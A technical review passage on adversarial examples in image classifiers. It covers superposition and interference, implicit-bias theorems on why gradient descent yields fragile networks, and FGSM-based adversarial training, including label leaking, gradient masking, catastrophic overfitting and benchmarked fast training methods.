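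Gorton and Lewis take seriously the possibility that superposition is the primary cause of adversarial examples, but they accept that their results are compatible with several causes. In ResNet18, they changed robustness and observed a sign of reduced superposition. They couldn't test whether changing superposition affects robustness, which is what matters for the explanation.

### Interference and transfer

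In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) studied a classification task in which every possible input has a known correct class. Each input lists amounts of evidence for several classes, and the correct class is the one with the largest total. A network of two linear layers compresses the evidence into fewer numbers than there are classes, then computes a score for each class. An attack counts as successful only if it changes the prediction without changing the correct class.

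A made-up network with four classes and two hidden numbers shows how such an attack can work. Suppose classes 1 and 3 lie at opposite ends of one axis, and classes 2 and 4 at opposite ends of the other. If xᵢ is the evidence for class i, the score for class 1 is x₁ − x₃ and the score for class 2 is x₂ − x₄. For the evidence (0.6, 0.5, 0.1, 0.1), these scores are 0.5 and 0.4, and the network correctly predicts class 1. If an attacker raises x₃ by 0.1 and lowers x₄ by 0.1, the scores become 0.4 and 0.5, so the network predicts class 2. Class 1 still has the most evidence, and the evidence for classes 1 and 2 hasn't changed. With four hidden numbers, each class could have its own axis. The attacker would then have to give another class more evidence than class 1, which would change the correct answer too.

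Stevinson and colleagues found no adversarial examples in 1,000 attempts, at any budget they tested, when the network had as many hidden units as classes. When they kept the number of hidden units fixed and added classes, robust accuracy fell. All of these networks were linear, so linearity can't explain the difference between them. They present their account as a refinement of the linear explanation. In their account, linearity makes gradient attacks possible, and interference determines which directions are sensitive.

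They also compared perturbations found by PGD with the best perturbation calculated from the weights. The cosine similarity was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions, where 1 means identical directions. This is weaker support than it may seem, because in a linear network the best Euclidean perturbation is proportional to the gradient of the difference between two scores, and PGD follows a gradient of the loss. The two should therefore agree closely regardless of how the weights were produced.

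Their results on transfer are more informative. They trained networks from different random starting weights on three kinds of data and, for each kind, tested whether attacks transferred between networks in 45 pairs. When the inputs were independent, the networks arranged their features differently and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the evidence for classes tended to occur in pairs, 33% transferred. When every class tended to occur with its neighbours in a fixed circular order, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement and 98% of attacks transferred.

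The arrangement matters in the four-class example. If a second network puts class 1 opposite class 4 and class 2 opposite class 3, the same perturbation changes its first two scores from 0.5 and 0.4 to 0.6 and 0.3, which makes the correct answer more secure. In the 2014 account, networks share errors because they learn similar linear weights from the same data. The later experiments show that correlations in the data can make the weights similar by leaving few good arrangements to choose from.

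Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers, networks that process a picture as a sequence of patches, on four collections of small pictures. They inserted a narrow layer just before the final scores. For each successful attack, they measured how much the perturbation raised or lowered each class score and correlated these changes with the pattern expected from the overlaps between the classes' weights. They left out the original and target classes, which would have raised the correlation automatically.

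On CIFAR-10, the average correlation was 0.89 when the narrow layer had 2 units and 0.16 when it had 10, one for each class. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it fell from 0.61 with 20 units to 0.34 with 100. Stronger weight decay produced the same effect in networks without a narrow layer. As the decay increased, the number of directions in which the activations varied fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

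The highest correlations come from unusual networks. The CIFAR-10 network with 2 units classified only 58.7% of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 89.3% with 10 units. With only two units, an attack also has few ways to move a picture from one class to another, so it is more likely to match the predicted pattern. In the networks closest to normal practice, overlap between the classes explains little about the form of the attacks. Interference in earlier layers might explain more, but measuring it would require a reliable way to find the features there. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability, and that it may be a secondary cause in networks with spare capacity.

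### Training that leads to a fragile network

The training algorithm may also be responsible. Many settings of the weights can fit the same training data, and gradient descent tends to reach some of them rather than others. Researchers call this tendency implicit bias and usually study it to explain why networks do well on new data. The theorems about random weights in the previous section show that networks can be fragile before training, but they don't show whether training should remove the fragility.

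Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, prove that gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps, can converge to a non-robust network even when a robust one exists. Their result covers two-layer ReLU networks of any width that separate two classes, trained with the logistic loss or a similar exponential loss.

The proof builds on an earlier theorem about what happens after a network classifies all its training examples correctly. The loss can still fall if the weights grow, so they grow without limit, but their direction settles down. In the limit it satisfies the first-order conditions, known as the KKT conditions, for the following problem:

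make the sum of the squared weights as small as possible, with a score of at least 1 on the correct side for every training example

In a linear model, small weights make the classifier robust, because the Euclidean distance from an input to the boundary is the score divided by the norm of the weights. In a network with a hidden layer, small weights and robustness can conflict.

Vardi and colleagues illustrate the conflict with d training examples at right angles to one another. For d = 784, each example has a single entry of 28 and zeros elsewhere, and half of the examples belong to each class. One network gives each example x its own neuron, with weights 2x/784 and a bias of −1. Each example activates only its own neuron, and a perturbation needs a Euclidean norm of at least 14 to activate another. A second network halves these weights and sets the biases to zero. It gives every training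 example the same score as the first network, but the sum of its squared weights, including biases and output weights, is about 785 instead of 1,572.

The second network is much easier to attack. Without the negative biases, every neuron is on the verge of becoming active. An attacker can change 392 entries of an example of the first class by 0.14 each, one for every neuron of the other class. Each of these neurons then contributes −0.005 to the score, which falls from 1 to −1. The perturbation has a Euclidean norm of only 2.8. As in the linear explanation, many tiny changes add up, but here the cause is a solution with small weights that makes all the neurons easy to activate.

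The general theorem assumes that all training examples have norm √d and are nearly orthogonal, and that each class makes up at least a fixed share of them. The number of examples, m, can be at most about d if they are almost exactly orthogonal and about √d if they are random. Under these assumptions, for every network that satisfies the limiting conditions, a perturbation with norm at most a constant times √(d/m) changes the prediction on every training example, while a robust network would withstand one with norm proportional to √d. The perturbation points in the direction of the sum of one class's examples minus the sum of the other's, so the same perturbation works on every network that training might reach.

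The theorem concerns only training examples, and the limit on their number excludes most real datasets. In experiments with random inputs, Vardi and colleagues used up to d^1.5 examples, far more than the theorem allows. At least 92% of the examples had margins close to the smallest, and a single small perturbation changed the predictions on all of those. Widening the network from 100 to 8,000 neurons made almost no difference.

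*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extends the result to new inputs and much larger training sets. It assumes that the data form k clusters whose centres are nearly at right angles, and that each cluster belongs to one class. With enough training examples to represent every cluster, gradient flow leads to a network that classifies new inputs accurately, but a perturbation of size √(d/k), up to a constant, fools it on nearly all of them. Fooling a network with one neuron per cluster would take a perturbation larger than √d/8.

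Relative to the size of an input, the perturbation in this theorem shrinks like 1/√k, where k is the number of clusters. The theorem therefore predicts no special fragility for a handful of clusters, even if the input has many dimensions. Its assumptions are also demanding. If the clusters are as wide as the distance of their centres from zero, the stated condition requires about 1.4 million input dimensions for even two clusters. A 224 × 224 colour photograph has enough dimensions for about 300 clusters when they are very tight and their centres are exactly perpendicular.

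The theorem also supports part of the 2014 account of transfer. Frei and colleagues compare the trained network with a linear classifier whose weights are the sum of one class's cluster centres minus the sum of the other's. Near a given input, the robust network responds only to changes along the direction of one cluster, while the linear classifier responds to changes along all k. The trained ReLU network is nonlinear but is also sensitive to all k directions. A single perturbation therefore works on many inputs and against many networks. Goodfellow and colleagues would have expected this from networks that resemble the same linear classifier.

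### Changing the labels or the activation

*Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes what individual neurons learn on data of this kind under ordinary gradient descent from small random weights, when the clusters are exactly perpendicular and the output weights are fixed. Each neuron's weights approach an average of the cluster centres in its class, whereas a robust network would have separate neurons for separate clusters. An attacker can reduce the neuron's response by moving the input in the opposite direction to this average, which takes a much smaller change than moving it from one cluster to another.

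More detailed labels solve the problem in this setting. Li and colleagues prove that if the training labels identify each example's cluster as well as its class, the same kind of network learns the clusters separately. Combining its outputs into the original two classes gives a classifier that withstands perturbations proportional to √d, the best possible rate. They also find that finer labels improve robustness in experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The fragility therefore results from gradient descent combined with labels that don't distinguish the clusters.

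The activation function also affects which features a network learns. *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (Min and Vidal, 2024) replaces ReLU with a version that multiplies its output by cosᵖ⁻¹(x, w), where the cosine measures how closely the input x aligns with the neuron's weights w. Setting p = 1 gives ordinary ReLU. If a class has four perpendicular clusters, a neuron that points along their average has a cosine of 0.5 with each centre, so with p = 3 its response to each is a quarter of ReLU's. A neuron that points at one centre keeps its full response to that cluster. Training therefore favours neurons that specialise in a single cluster.

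Min and Vidal first supported this with experiments and a partial analysis, then proved it a year later in *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs* (2025). They place the cluster centres at a distance of 1 from the origin and at right angles to one another, so any two are √2 apart. No classifier can reliably withstand perturbations of half that distance, about 0.71. They prove that for p above 2, gradient flow from small starting weights leads to a network that can withstand perturbations close to this limit, without adversarial training. The proof uses a squared-error loss and requires tight clusters.

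In an experiment with 20 clusters in 2,000 dimensions, Min and Vidal's network with p = 3 was nearly as robust as possible, unlike ordinary two-layer and four-layer ReLU networks, a network with tanh activations, and logistic regression. So gradient descent doesn't always produce a fragile network, even on the data for which Frei and colleagues proved that it does with ReLU. But Min and Vidal chose the activation to suit data with known, perpendicular clusters, which real images aren't guaranteed to have.

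Even where the limit of training is robust, gradient descent may take too long to get close to it. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, analyse a ReLU network with two neurons and two training examples, at −1 and 1 on a line. The most robust boundary is at 0, and gradient descent converges to it, but slowly. After t steps, the boundary's distance from 0 is a constant divided by a number that grows like ln(t). The constant depends on the starting weights and is nonzero for almost all of them. At that rate, a boundary off by 0.1 after a thousand steps would still be off by 0.05 after a million and 0.025 after a trillion.

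Smorodinsky and colleagues think larger networks are unlikely to converge faster, but they prove the rate only for this network. Slow convergence is also a problem for the theorems about fragile networks, because these theorems describe a limit that ordinary training may never approach. To get close to that limit in their experiments, Vardi and colleagues kept raising the learning rate until the loss was below 10⁻³⁰. The analysis by Li and colleagues doesn't depend on the limit, since it shows that neurons learn averaged features within a finite number of steps.

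## Training on signed-step examples

Ordinary training lowers the loss on the training pictures, but the loss may still be high on slightly altered versions of them. Adversarial training lowers the loss on those versions too, by alternating two steps. The trainer first changes each picture to raise the loss, with the weights fixed, and then changes the weights to lower the loss on the altered pictures. Ideally, the first step would find the perturbation that raises the loss most within the size limit, but FGSM takes only a single signed step.

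### The 2014 objective

Goodfellow and colleagues trained on a mixture of unaltered and altered pictures, minimising

α · J(θ, x, y) + (1 − α) · J(θ, x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)), y)

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy set α to 0.5 in all their experiments, so the losses on the original and altered pictures counted equally. Their first guess worked well enough that they didn't try other values. They computed new perturbations at every update, so the altered pictures always targeted the current version of the model.

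The linear model with 100 inputs shows the effect of the altered half. A signed step with ε = 0.25 lowered its score from 2 to −0.5. A training step on this altered input, with a learning rate of 0.1, raises the helpful weights from 0.1 to 0.147 and lowers the unhelpful ones from 0.1 to 0.022. The score on the original input rises to 7.9, and a new signed step lowers it only to 5.5. The sum of the absolute weights, which determines how far an attacker can shift the score, falls from 10 to 9.7, whereas the ordinary training step raised it to 10.2.

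The sign function is flat everywhere except at zero, so gradient descent cannot account for how the perturbation will change when the weights do. Goodfellow and colleagues also tried perturbations without this problem, such as small rotations of the input towards the gradient, but these improved the network much less. They suspected that such examples were too easy.

### Logistic regression: a penalty inside the loss

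For logistic regression, we can write the loss after the attack exactly. Let the label y be +1 or −1, so that the ordinary loss is

log(1 + e^(−y(w·x + b)))

The signed step moves each input against the correct answer, which makes the perturbation −εy · sign(w). Its effect on y(w·x + b) is −εy² times the sum of the absolute weights, written ‖w‖₁. Since y² is 1, the loss on the altered input is

log(1 + e^(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b)))

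Training on signed steps therefore subtracts ε‖w‖₁ from the margin of every example. (The formula printed in the 2014 paper also multiplies ε‖w‖₁ by y, which is right only for the class +1. For the other class, it would make the attack helpful.)

An ordinary ℓ₁ weight penalty adds λ‖w‖₁ to the loss, while adversarial training subtracts a similar term from the margin. The ℓ₁ penalty's pressure on the weights is always λ. The pressure from adversarial training is ε times the probability that the model gives to the wrong label after the attack. In the 100-input example, this is 0.25 × 0.62 = 0.16. With a margin of 10 instead of 2, the pressure would be about 0.0001, so the adversarial penalty nearly vanishes once the model is confident enough to withstand the attack. If the model is too simple to reach such margins, the penalty remains and makes the fit worse.

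A weight penalty overestimates the possible damage even more when there are several classes, because it treats each class score as if an attacker could perturb it separately. A single perturbation usually can't align with the weights of every class. The overestimate is larger still in a deep network. Goodfellow and colleagues got good results on MNIST from adversarial training with ε = 0.25, but an ℓ₁ penalty on the first layer with a coefficient of only 0.0025 left the network stuck at more than 5% error on the training data. Smaller coefficients brought no benefit.

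### Deep networks: a penalty on the input gradient

A deep network has no such exact formula, but the first-order approximation behind FGSM gives a similar result. A signed step raises the loss by about ε‖∇ₓJ‖₁, the budget times the sum of the absolute input-gradient entries. With equal weighting, the 2014 objective becomes

½J(x) + ½J(x + η) ≈ ½J(x) + ½(J(x) + ε‖∇ₓJ‖₁) = J(x) + (ε/2)‖∇ₓJ‖₁

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues state the proposition that, for a small enough budget, training on signed steps amounts to ordinary training with a penalty of weight ε/2 on the input gradient. If the attack has a Euclidean limit instead, the penalty uses the gradient's Euclidean norm. This is double backpropagation, which Drucker and LeCun proposed in 1991 to help networks do better on new data.

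The words "small enough" matter. In the 100-input example with ε = 0.25, the true objective is 0.55 and the approximation gives 0.28. The missing part is half the difference between the real rise in the loss and the predicted one:

½J(x) + ½J(x + η) = J(x) + (ε/2)‖∇ₓJ‖₁ + ½(real rise − predicted rise)

Training can lower this sum in two ways. It can flatten the loss around each picture, which gives real protection. It can also bend the loss so that the signed step raises it less than predicted, or even lowers it. The made-up two-input loss from the discussion of local linearity is an example, because it is lower at the end of the signed step but much higher at another corner of the box. A network with such a loss around every training picture would do very well on this objective but still be easy to attack.

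### The results of 2014

The first benefit Goodfellow and colleagues reported was better accuracy on ordinary digits. Adversarial training reduced the MNIST test error of a maxout network with dropout from 0.94% to 0.84%. That is a difference of ten digits out of 10,000 test images, which is too few to be convincing alone.

They then enlarged the network from 240 to 1,600 units per layer. Without adversarial training, the larger network overfitted slightly and had an error of 1.14%. The error on unaltered validation digits had levelled off, so they used the error on altered ones to decide when to stop training, then retrained on all 60,000 examples. With adversarial training, four of five runs reached 0.77% and the fifth 0.83%, for an average of 0.782%. This was the best published result for networks that aren't told which pixels are neighbours, though it was statistically indistinguishable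 from an earlier 0.79%.

Resistance to FGSM improved far more. The error rate on digits altered with ε = 0.25 fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, although the network was still 81.4% confident on average when it was wrong.

Training with random noise of the same maximum size gave no comparable protection, so the gain comes from the direction of the perturbation rather than its size. A network trained with +0.25 or −0.25 added at random to each pixel misclassified 86.2% of FGSM digits, and one trained with noise drawn uniformly between those values misclassified 90.4%. As in the 100-input example, random changes mostly cancel, so the noise seldom makes a training picture harder to classify.

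These tests used the same single-step attack as the training, so they can't show whether training flattened the loss or curved it. Two years later, a larger experiment produced a result that neither a flatter loss nor real robustness could explain.

### Labels that leak through the perturbation

Kurakin and colleagues applied adversarial training to Inception v3 on ImageNet, replacing half of each batch with altered pictures. They chose the size of the alteration at random for each picture, because networks trained with one fixed size became robust only to that size. When they trained and tested with FGSM, the network correctly classified 76.6% of unaltered pictures and 88.7% of pictures altered by 8 grey levels, so the attack increased its accuracy.

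Their explanation is that FGSM uses the correct label to compute the perturbation, so the perturbation contains information about the label. In a two-class linear model, for example, one class always receives the same pattern and the other always receives its opposite, so a network that recognises the pattern can identify the class without using the digit itself. Kurakin and colleagues called this label leaking, and they count a label as leaked if the model correctly classifies an example made with the true label but misclassifies the matching example made without it.

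The effect disappeared when they trained and tested with steps towards the least likely class, which don't use the true label. Accuracy was then 77.3% on unaltered pictures and 73.4% with steps of 8 grey levels. They also checked the 2014 MNIST network and found that it leaked at most 79 labels out of 10,000, few compared with its errors under attack. Leaking therefore explains little of the fall in its error rate from 89.4% to 17.9%.

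For testing, "Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale" recommended replacing the true label in FGSM with the model's own prediction. Training on examples made this way raised accuracy under FGSM at 8 grey levels only from 37.9% to 40.9%, while training on steps towards the least likely class raised it to 76.2%.

Training on examples made without the true label didn't make the networks robust to stronger attacks either. After training on single steps towards the least likely class, Inception v3 classified 74.5% of pictures correctly under the same single-step attack at 8 grey levels. Under the iterative version it classified 3.0% correctly, compared with 1.8% for a network without adversarial training.

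*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) questions whether the label is the cause. In its experiments, accuracy was higher on altered pictures than on unaltered ones even when the attack didn't use the true labels. The paper links this to a slightly negative correlation between gradients at small budgets, which would mean that a step along the original gradient lowers the loss. The network would then not need to recognise any pattern to classify the altered pictures more accurately.

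### A loss that bends near the input

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) developed this second explanation in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*. They point out that a flexible network can minimise the loss on single-step examples without becoming robust, by making the single step miss the harmful perturbations. They call this a degenerate minimum and compare it to reward hacking, in which a system achieves its formal objective in a way its designer didn't intend.

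To find out whether this had happened, they compared the loss from a single step with the loss from an iterative attack on 1,000 pictures. The single-step loss was 19% of the iterative loss for an ordinary Inception v3 and 7% for the adversarially trained one. The average cosine similarity between the two perturbations fell from 0.13 to 0.02, so the single step pointed in an almost random direction relative to the iterative attack. The gradient's average norm was larger in the adversarially trained network, at 0.17 compared with 0.10 in the ordinary one. Adversarial training had left the loss steep but made it more curved, which is a case of gradient masking.

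Masking should leave a network vulnerable to perturbations computed on other networks, and this was true of the adversarially trained Inception v3. At a budget of 16 grey levels, its error rate was 26.6% on single steps computed on the network itself and 36.3% on those computed on Inception v4, a different network without adversarial training, so an attacker without access to the weights did better than one with them. The 2014 results contain a small sign of the same problem, since the adversarially trained MNIST network misclassified 17.9% of digits altered with its own gradient and 19.6% of those altered with the original network's.

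The curved loss surface also made the attack weaker against other models. Steps computed on the adversarially trained Inception v3 caused Inception v4 to misclassify 31.1% of images, compared with 39.2% for steps computed on an ordinary Inception v3. Adversarial training had therefore made FGSM produce weaker examples, as well as teaching the network to cope with strong ones.

Training on signed-step examples can easily make a model less linear, but this nonlinearity stops only attacks that rely on the gradient at the original image. This weakens the hope, held in 2014, that less linear models would resist attack.

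Tramèr and colleagues proposed also training on perturbations computed from several other, fixed networks. Training can't weaken these perturbations by distorting the network's own loss surface. One network trained this way won the first round of a 2017 competition on defences, in which the attackers didn't have the weights. The method is meant to defend against that kind of attacker, and isn't guaranteed to work against one who can compute the network's own gradients.

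### Sudden collapse

Masking can appear suddenly. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) reports that FGSM and PGD raise the loss by similar amounts early in FGSM training on CIFAR-10, but by very different amounts later. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) found that this change can be abrupt and named it catastrophic overfitting.

*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* describes a CIFAR-10 run, with a budget of 8 grey levels, in which the collapse came around epoch 23 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). Test accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, the PGD loss had never exceeded the FGSM loss by more than 5% on average, so the single step had been a good substitute for the stronger attack. Local linearity dropped sharply at the same time as the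 collapse. Collapse doesn't require a deep network. The paper also reports one in a network with a single convolutional layer, where even one filter could make the loss strongly nonlinear near the input.

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved the weights every 100 batches to see the collapse in more detail. Between two successive checkpoints, accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unaltered pictures rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine similarity between the training perturbation and the PGD perturbation fell from 0.82 to 0.00. Once the signed step no longer finds harmful perturbations, the network is in effect training on unaltered pictures, which explains why its accuracy on them improves.

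Pan then moved in a straight line from an average of recent weights, which was still robust, to the collapsed weights. Along this line, the training loss changed by at most 7.5%, while accuracy under PGD fell by about three-quarters. Pan concludes that the weights drift in a direction that barely changes the training loss, so training does not correct the drift. This result may depend on the set-up, because Pan used strong label smoothing, which keeps the loss fairly high even for correct answers and could hide a fall in the loss. In the run that collapsed at epoch 23, FGSM accuracy doubled, which suggests that the loss being minimised did fall clearly.

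A collapsed network can fail on perturbations smaller than the ones it trained on. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) took a network trained with signed steps of 8 grey levels and tested it with other step sizes in the same direction. Accuracy was high at 6 levels but dropped sharply at 2. Training had lowered the loss at the end of the full step but left a region of errors between that point and the original picture. Teymourian and colleagues call this epsilon overfitting. It resembles what Kurakin and colleagues saw with fixed perturbation sizes on ImageNet.

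Other accounts describe what the network learns instead. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the perturbation to the trigger in a backdoor attack, a pattern that makes a model give a particular answer whatever else the picture contains. This is close to the idea of label leaking. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that a collapsed network has almost completely lost the features that several classes share. That describes the damage well, but the loss could be either a cause or a result of the collapse.

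### Random starts

Wong and colleagues found a simple fix. They add random noise within the budget to the image, compute the gradient at the noisy image, take a signed step of size α, and clip each pixel's total change to the budget. The table shows their results on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8 grey levels. The PGD attack used 50 steps and 10 restarts.

| Start of the step | Step size | Unaltered | PGD | Minutes |
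|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original picture | 8 levels | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12 |
| Original picture, training stopped early | 8 levels | 71.1% | 38.9% | 8 |
| Perturbation from the previous batch | 8 levels | 86.0% | 42.4% | 12 |
| Random point | 8 levels | 85.3% | 44.0% | 12 |
| Random point | 10 levels | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12 |
| Random point | 16 levels | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12 |
| Seven-step PGD training | – | 82.5% | 50.7% | 69 |

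Each epoch takes about twice as much computation as an ordinary one, since the perturbation and the weights need separate backward passes. In Wong and colleagues' comparison, PGD training with the same speed-ups was 4.6 points more robust than this method and took almost six times as long, although they describe the two as equally effective.

One proposed explanation for why random starts help is that they make the perturbations more varied. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* tested this by forcing PGD perturbations to the corners of the box during training, which removes most of the variety. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for normal PGD training, so variety wasn't essential.

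The paper's own explanation is that a random start makes the perturbation shorter. Some pixels start on the wrong side and don't reach their limit. The average squared change per pixel is at most

ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε)

With ε = 8, a step of 10 levels from a random start typically changes a pixel by 7.1 levels. A step of 16 moves every pixel to the limit of 8 wherever it started, and training collapsed at this setting. The signed step is more reliable over a shorter distance because the loss is closer to linear there. If this explanation is right, plain FGSM with a shorter step should work as well as a random start. With early stopping, accuracy under PGD was 45.4% for a step of 7 levels without randomness, 45.6% for a random start, and 36.4% for the full step of 8.

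A shorter step only moves the problem to larger budgets. In the same paper, random starts raised the largest budget at which FGSM training worked from 6 grey levels to 9, but at 10 levels robust accuracy was zero. Even with early stopping, robust accuracy at 16 levels was 22.2%, compared with 30.7% for ten-step PGD training.

### Keeping the loss straight

The paper's remedy, GradAlign, directly penalizes curvature in the loss. It computes the input gradient at the picture and at a random point within the perturbation budget, then adds a penalty that shrinks as the cosine similarity of the two gradients rises. The similarity is 1 if the loss is linear within the budget and 0 if the gradients are at right angles. With this penalty, FGSM training didn't collapse at any budget the paper tested, and its robust accuracy came close to that of ten-step PGD training. The drawback is the extra computation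 needed to differentiate the input gradients with respect to the weights.

You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, change the loss instead of the attack. The usual loss is a convex function of the class scores z, and its curvature with respect to them is at most ½. If a perturbation changes the scores from z to z′, the loss on the altered picture is therefore at most

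J(z) + (z′ − z) · ∇_z J(z) + ¼‖z′ − z‖²

Here the squared Euclidean norm measures how much the scores changed. You and Lee train on this upper bound. In the 100-input example, treated as a softmax over two classes, the loss after the signed step is 0.97 and the bound is 1.21.

The bound is more useful when the loss curves over the step. Suppose the signed step raised the score from 2 to 10. The loss on the altered picture would be almost zero, so ordinary adversarial training would barely penalise the change. The bound would be about 7.2, because it also penalises large score changes that favour the correct class. But it covers only the perturbation that the attack found, not the worst one in the box.

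That limitation may explain the mixed results. On CIFAR-10, the bound raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 45.2% to 47.0% for N-FGSM, a method that starts from stronger noise and doesn't clip the perturbation to the budget. Training time rose from 0.58 to 0.70 hours. PGD training reached 48.3% in 2.34 hours, or 49.9% with the bound. But with Wong and colleagues' random starts, the bound lowered accuracy from 43.3% to 38.5%. You and Lee suggest that the bound smoothed the loss around poorly chosen perturbations. The bound also tends to reduce accuracy on unaltered pictures, so they offer a version that gradually returns to the usual loss.

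### Adjusting the step and resetting the weights

SORA, the method of Teymourian and colleagues, chooses the step size from the curvature. The slope of the loss along the signed step is ‖∇ₓJ‖₁ at the start. The backward pass that updates the weights can also supply the slope at the end. Let v be the slope at the end divided by the slope at the start. If the loss is quadratic along a step of length α, it peaks at

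α / (1 − v)

For the two-input loss, the slope along the diagonal falls from 1.2 to −2.8 over the full step, so v is −2.33 and the formula gives 0.3 of the step, exactly where the loss peaked. SORA uses a running average of v from earlier batches, which takes almost no extra computation. It then draws each pixel's step at random between zero and the estimated best length.

On CIFAR-10, the method almost always chose the longest step allowed, a sign that the loss stayed fairly straight. On PathMNIST, a collection of medical images, it kept adjusting. The other fast methods in this comparison did badly there:

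| Training method | PathMNIST, AutoAttack | ImageNet-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| N-FGSM | 1.9% | 15.5% |
| AAER | 1.9% | 17.2% |
| SORA | 35.5% | 18.6% |

AAER penalises altered images whose loss is lower than the original's. Teymourian and colleagues used the same settings for SORA throughout and the best published settings for the other methods. They also searched for better settings for those methods, but found none that worked on PathMNIST without performing much worse elsewhere. So a repair may work on CIFAR-10 partly because the problem is milder there.

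Pan's repair is based on the idea of drifting weights. During training, the program keeps a running average of the weights, which changes too slowly to follow a sudden collapse. After each epoch, it measures accuracy under a ten-step attack on 1,000 held-out pictures. If accuracy falls more than 8 points below its best value, the program replaces the weights with their average. Pan combined this reset with a loss that keeps the scores for original and altered pictures close together. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the reset, and none of four collapsed with it. The runs with the reset averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack.

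The evidence for the reset is weak, because it occurred in only one of those four runs. In that run, raising the threshold from 8 points to 10 made the reset come one epoch too late, and accuracy ended at 7.9% instead of 50.6%. Pan notes that four runs without a collapse are statistically consistent with a collapse rate as high as 53%. The reset can't rescue plain FGSM training, because the average drifts along with the weights. In another run, the check missed a loss of robustness on the test pictures because accuracy on the held-out ones stayed high.

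### Cost and accuracy compared with multi-step training

Published figures for these methods often come from different networks and schedules. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) retrained more than twenty methods with the same network, data and number of epochs. The table shows some of their CIFAR-10 results at a budget of 8 grey levels, averaged over three runs. LIET removes information about the label from the training attack, and NuAT penalises differences between the scores for original and altered pictures.

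| Training method | Unaltered | AutoAttack | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 69.2% | 37.3% | 33 |
| FGSM with random start | 77.7% | 43.1% | 32 |
| N-FGSM | 78.6% | 47.8% | 32 |
| GradAlign | 79.4% | 48.0% | 94 |
| LIET | 80.7% | 50.0% | 43 |
| NuAT | 81.0% | 50.1% | 49 |
| PGD | 85.4% | 44.3% | 116 |
| PGD with averaged weights | 82.4% | 50.5% | 117 |

The fast methods should be compared with the last row, since it also uses averaged weights. LIET and NuAT came within half a point of it in about 40% of the time. Pan's later method, tested under the same protocol, matched it in 63 minutes. The 37.3% for plain FGSM makes that method look better than it is, because Pan and Yao kept the checkpoint with the best accuracy under PGD on held-out images. If they had kept the final weights of a collapsed run, the figure would have been close to zero.

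On Tiny-ImageNet, which has larger pictures and more classes, LIET slightly exceeded PGD training with averaged weights, 19.9% to 19.8%, again in about 40% of the time. GradAlign took longer than PGD training and reached only 17.9%. NuAT, the best of the fast methods in the CIFAR-10 table, fell to 10.2%, about half the PGD figure. Single-step training can therefore match multi-step training in less than half the time, but a good result on one dataset does not reliably predict a good result on another. Anyone who uses it on new data still needs to run a multi-step attack to check whether the network has collapsed.
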